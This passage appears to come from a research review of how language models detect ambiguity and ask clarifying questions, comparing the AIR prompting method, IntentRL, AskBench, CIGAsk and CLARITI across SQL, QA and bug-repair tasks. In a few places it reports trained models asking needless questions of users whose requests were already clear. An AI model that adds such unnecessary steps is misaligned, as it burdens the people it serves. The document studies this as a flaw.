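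Although AmbiQT is a new benchmark, most of its ambiguity is of a kind also found in AMBROSIA. In AMBROSIA, a question about required experience could refer to a column of minimum years or one of preferred years. In AmbiQT, a question about students' ids could refer to admission numbers or roll numbers. Saparina and Lapata say this overlap makes generalisation possible. The less familiar kinds, optional joins and stored totals, account for 389 of the 3,046 questions in the original AmbiQT, or 13%. A model could therefore reach 49.1% full coverage without handling either of them. Neither benchmark includes ambiguity about ties or counting, which gave the models in SpecBridge so much trouble.

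Both benchmarks also test text-to-SQL and measure how many readings of a question a model lists, so the AmbiQT result doesn't show whether the model would ask a good clarifying question.

### Finding readings without training

*Probing Ambiguity* presents a method called AIR, short for Adversarial Intent Resolution, that needs no training. It prompts an existing model in several steps:

1. The model states the most likely reading and how confident it is that no other reading is reasonable. If its confidence is 95% or more, the search ends there.
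2. Otherwise, a second prompt shows the model that reading and asks for a genuinely different one. AIR discards an alternative if the model's confidence in it is below 50%. The search repeats until the model finds nothing new or has five readings.
3. The model writes a query for each reading, and tries again if the database reports an error.
4. A program runs the queries and drops any reading that gives the same result as another.
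5. If at least two readings are left, the model writes a question that shows the user how their results differ.

For example, a user asks for "$150 wellness programs and day spas". The database returns two places if the price applies to both, and six if it applies only to the wellness programs. AIR describes both results and asks which one the user meant. If the results had been the same, AIR would have answered without asking.

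*Probing Ambiguity* compares AIR with IntentRL on AMBROSIA's 440 test questions, ambiguous and clear together. In one condition, the prompt contains the whole database. In the other, it contains only the schema, since a company may not want to send its data to an outside model. AIR's program still runs the queries on the full database in both conditions. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall:

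| System | With contents | Schema only | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentRL | 0.786 | 0.618 | 21% |
| AIR with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.729 | 0.679 | 7% |
| AIR with Gemma 4 26B | 0.640 | 0.578 | 10% |
| AIR with gpt-oss-20b | 0.718 | 0.626 | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, single prompt | 0.610 | 0.548 | 10% |

IntentRL is ahead when it has access to the data but falls behind AIR when it doesn't. *Probing Ambiguity* suggests that IntentRL learned shortcuts during training that depend on the data. This is plausible because AMBROSIA's databases contain deliberate overlaps, such as the one class that all the gyms offer. A model with access to the data could learn to treat such an overlap as a sign of ambiguity, but few real databases would have such a convenient clue.

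But the experiment doesn't identify any particular shortcut, and IntentRL's loss could have a simpler cause. A model that can't see the data has to guess details such as whether a table stores a genre as "Horror" or "horror", and small models may guess worse. AIR's loss was nearly twice as large with gpt-oss-20b, which uses only about 3.6 billion parameters at a time, as with Sonnet. The experiment doesn't compare the untrained Qwen3 4B with and without the data. That comparison would show how much of the loss comes from training.

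The size of the loss also depends on the measure. *Probing Ambiguity* counts the questions for which a system returns every listed result and nothing else. By this measure, IntentRL improved slightly without the data, from 89 questions to 102, while AIR with Sonnet fell from 216 to 204.

On AmbiQT, hiding the data made little difference to either system. IntentRL's F1 fell from 0.594 to 0.570 and AIR's from 0.686 to 0.675. A duplicate column is visible in the schema, so neither system needs the data to find it. AmbiQT therefore can't show whether IntentRL relies on shortcuts that fail elsewhere.

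AIR has a higher F1 on AmbiQT, but IntentRL has higher full coverage, at 52.5% against 43.9% when both are given the data. (IntentRL's figure differs from Saparina and Lapata's 49.1% because the evaluations aren't identical.) IntentRL produces more queries, which helps it find every reading but also leads to more wrong or unnecessary results. In the AMBROSIA comparison, it gave five queries for every question, although it was trained to give one answer to a clear request. About 40% of those queries returned the same result as another query. A user who has to read the results would probably prefer AIR, while one who most needs to avoid missing a reading might prefer IntentRL.

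AIR isn't entirely independent of AMBROSIA either, since its prompts include five AMBROSIA examples. It also makes several calls to the model and takes about 40 seconds per request with Sonnet. *Probing Ambiguity* scores only the readings AIR finds and leaves the quality of AIR's questions to future work. Still, AIR's results on AmbiQT suggest that a strong general model can find many readings if a prompt forces it to look for a different one. A developer with access to such a model may not need a smaller model's training to transfer.

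### From databases to other tasks

The most direct way to test transfer to another task would be to train a model on ambiguous database requests and then, without further training, give it ambiguous requests of another kind.

Saparina and Lapata tested their AMBROSIA-trained model outside databases, but on clear questions. It scored 92.4% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, compared with 92.2% before training. On MMLU, which covers general knowledge, it scored 80.2% compared with 80.0%. The training didn't harm these abilities, but the tests don't show whether the model got better at noticing ambiguity in other settings. Saparina and Lapata trained a separate model on Abg-CoQA for conversations about passages.

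ACT's results have the same limitation. Chen and colleagues improved models on financial questions, passages and text-to-SQL, but they trained separately for each task. Although the training method works on all three, a model trained only on AmbigSQL might be no better than before at asking clarifying questions about a financial table.

The existing models would make a direct test fairly easy. Researchers could run the AMBROSIA-trained IntentRL model on Abg-CoQA and compare its score with those of the untrained model and the model trained on Abg-CoQA. A score between those two would suggest partial transfer. They would also need a control model trained in the same way on only the clear AMBROSIA questions, because practice with the answer format could also raise the score.

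Skill might transfer better to some questions than to others. If someone asks what the pupils in a story were reading, the answer could be "novels" or the title of a particular book. That ambiguity resembles the one in AMBROSIA's question about whether a bank or one of its branches issued a CD. Working out whom "his" refers to is less like anything in AMBROSIA.

### Do models trained to ask keep asking elsewhere?

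Experiments outside databases offer some indirect evidence that the skill transfers. Zhao and colleagues trained their AskBench model on mathematical and medical questions with missing details, then also tested it on other subjects. Its tendency to ask for missing details carried over almost completely to difficult science questions from a set called GPQA-d, where the share of cases in which it obtained every missing detail before answering rose from 15.0% to 83.6%. On mathematics, which was part of its training, the share rose from 34.0% to 83.0%.

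The model's accuracy on the incomplete science questions rose from 9.0% to 46.3%. Its accuracy on the complete versions also rose, from 30.9% to 49.7%, so better questioning probably explains only part of the gain.

The two subjects are also not fully independent, because Zhao and colleagues used the same prompts to remove details from both, and one judge model supplied both the training rewards and the test scores. The model could have learned what those prompts tend to remove or what that judge accepts. In a sample of 50 conversations, other judges agreed with it at least 96% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, but less often on the questions asked along the way.

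Another of their experiments comes closer to testing transfer to a new kind of problem. They trained a second model to correct false claims, such as the claim that the diabetes drug metformin works mainly by stimulating insulin. When they gave this model questions with missing details, it obtained all the details in 80.7% of cases, compared with 67.9% for the model trained on missing details. But the second model also asked a needless question after it already had everything in 14.1% of cases, compared with 3.0% for the other model. Willingness to ask seems to transfer more easily than knowing when to stop. The earlier IN3 result fits this pattern, since training made the AskBench model question users whose tasks were already clear.

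As with IntentRL, supervised fine-tuning carried over less well than reinforcement learning. A fine-tuned version of the AskBench model got better at asking for missing details, but its score on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, fell from 0.526 to 0.247. The score of the version trained with reinforcement learning rose to 0.606. Both comparisons use small models, so the results may not apply to the much larger models in commercial assistants.

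When Li and colleagues say CIGAsk transfers across datasets, they mean that the same training method works when they train a new model on each one. They also tested a trained model on two unfamiliar sets of general-knowledge questions. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of TriviaQA questions and 9.4% of NQ Open questions, compared with 87.3% of the ambiguous financial questions in PACIFIC.

Li and colleagues interpret the low rates as restraint, which is reasonable if nearly all the questions are clear. That is doubtful for NQ Open, because its questions come from the same collection as AmbigQA's, and 79% of the AmbigQA examples that Li and colleagues used count as ambiguous. If a similar share of NQ Open's questions are ambiguous, the model failed to ask about most of the ambiguous ones, and its habit of asking didn't transfer very well.

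### What is worth asking about a bug?

Even a model that readily asks questions must identify which missing details matter. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this in software engineering, where an AI agent reads a fault report, called an issue, and tries to repair the program. The program's tests show whether the repair works.

The researchers began with 112 real issues that experts had marked as poorly specified, and sorted the missing information into six categories. GPT-5 then rewrote 500 issues to leave out selected categories of information. On a sample of 700 rewritten issues, the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

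To see which omissions did the most harm, they used Shapley values, which here estimate how much the presence of each category of information changes the predicted chance of success, averaged over combinations of the other categories. Error information, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, had the highest value at 0.183, followed by implementation details at 0.098 and expected behaviour at 0.057. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is only a rough guide.

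Vijayvargiya and colleagues used these values as weights in the reward for CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes clarifying questions for the agent. The reward also favours questions that the user can answer, and discourages generic questions and those that the issue already answers. The table shows how the weights compare with what the models asked about:

| Missing information | Weight | GPT-5's questions | CLARITI's questions |
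|---|---|---|---|
| Error information | 0.340 | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| Implementation details | 0.184 | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Version and environment | 0.163 | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps to reproduce the fault | 0.143 | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| Expected behaviour | 0.105 | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| External references | 0.065 | 2.2% | 5.5% |

CLARITI asks about errors much more often than GPT-5 does. It asks less about implementation details despite their high weight, perhaps because people who report faults often can't say how to fix them.

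On 250 issues, the agent succeeded 22.4% of the time without clarification and 41.6% with the complete issue. It succeeded 35.6% of the time with GPT-5's questions and 36.8% with CLARITI's, a difference of three issues. But CLARITI asked fewer questions, 3.0 per issue compared with GPT-5's 5.1. The training and test issues came from different software projects, so this is transfer to new projects within the same task, much like transfer to new databases.

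The results suggest that asking is partly a general skill and partly a specialised one. GPT-5 helped the agent almost as much as CLARITI did without any training on this task, so general ability accounts for much of the benefit. Knowing which details matter in a bug report mainly reduced the number of questions the user had to answer. It also made CLARITI's questions more useful, since the agent's success rate fell to 32.0% when Vijayvargiya and colleagues left the weights out of the training.

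Those weights would not help with database questions, because a crash message doesn't show how to average film prices. The preference for answerable questions seems more general. Without that part of the reward, the agent's success rate was 24.4%, hardly better than when it asked no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that answerable questions tend to ask for things users can see or do, such as sharing an error message or running a command. Similarly, database users may know what they need but not the formula for it.

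### Which parts of the skill could carry over?

None of these experiments tests the parts of the skill separately, so any division between what transfers and what doesn't is an inference.

The habit of looking for a second reading could plausibly carry over to other tasks. AIR's instruction to find a different interpretation doesn't depend on SQL, so a model could also follow it when asked to write a wedding speech. Training that rewards a model for listing readings might strengthen the same habit, which would fit IntentRL's result on AmbiQT.

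A model's willingness to ask probably carries over too, but it may need adjusting for the new task. IntentRL's training set consisted mostly of ambiguous requests, so the model might offer many needless alternatives in a setting where most requests are clear.

Knowledge of databases is much less likely to help elsewhere. An assistant needs to know how `LIMIT 1` and joins work to notice the choices about ties and counting. Other tasks require their own knowledge, which general practice at asking doesn't teach. CLARITI, for example, found obvious gaps in an issue but was less reliable than GPT-5 when spotting the gap required a deep understanding of the code.

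Whether an assistant can check by execution also depends on the task. A programming assistant could write code for two readings of a request and run both on the same inputs, much as AIR runs two queries. An assistant cannot do this for a question about documents or a request for a wedding speech, so it would have to judge whether a choice matters enough to ask about. If it had relied on execution to discard harmless differences, it might then ask about many more of them.
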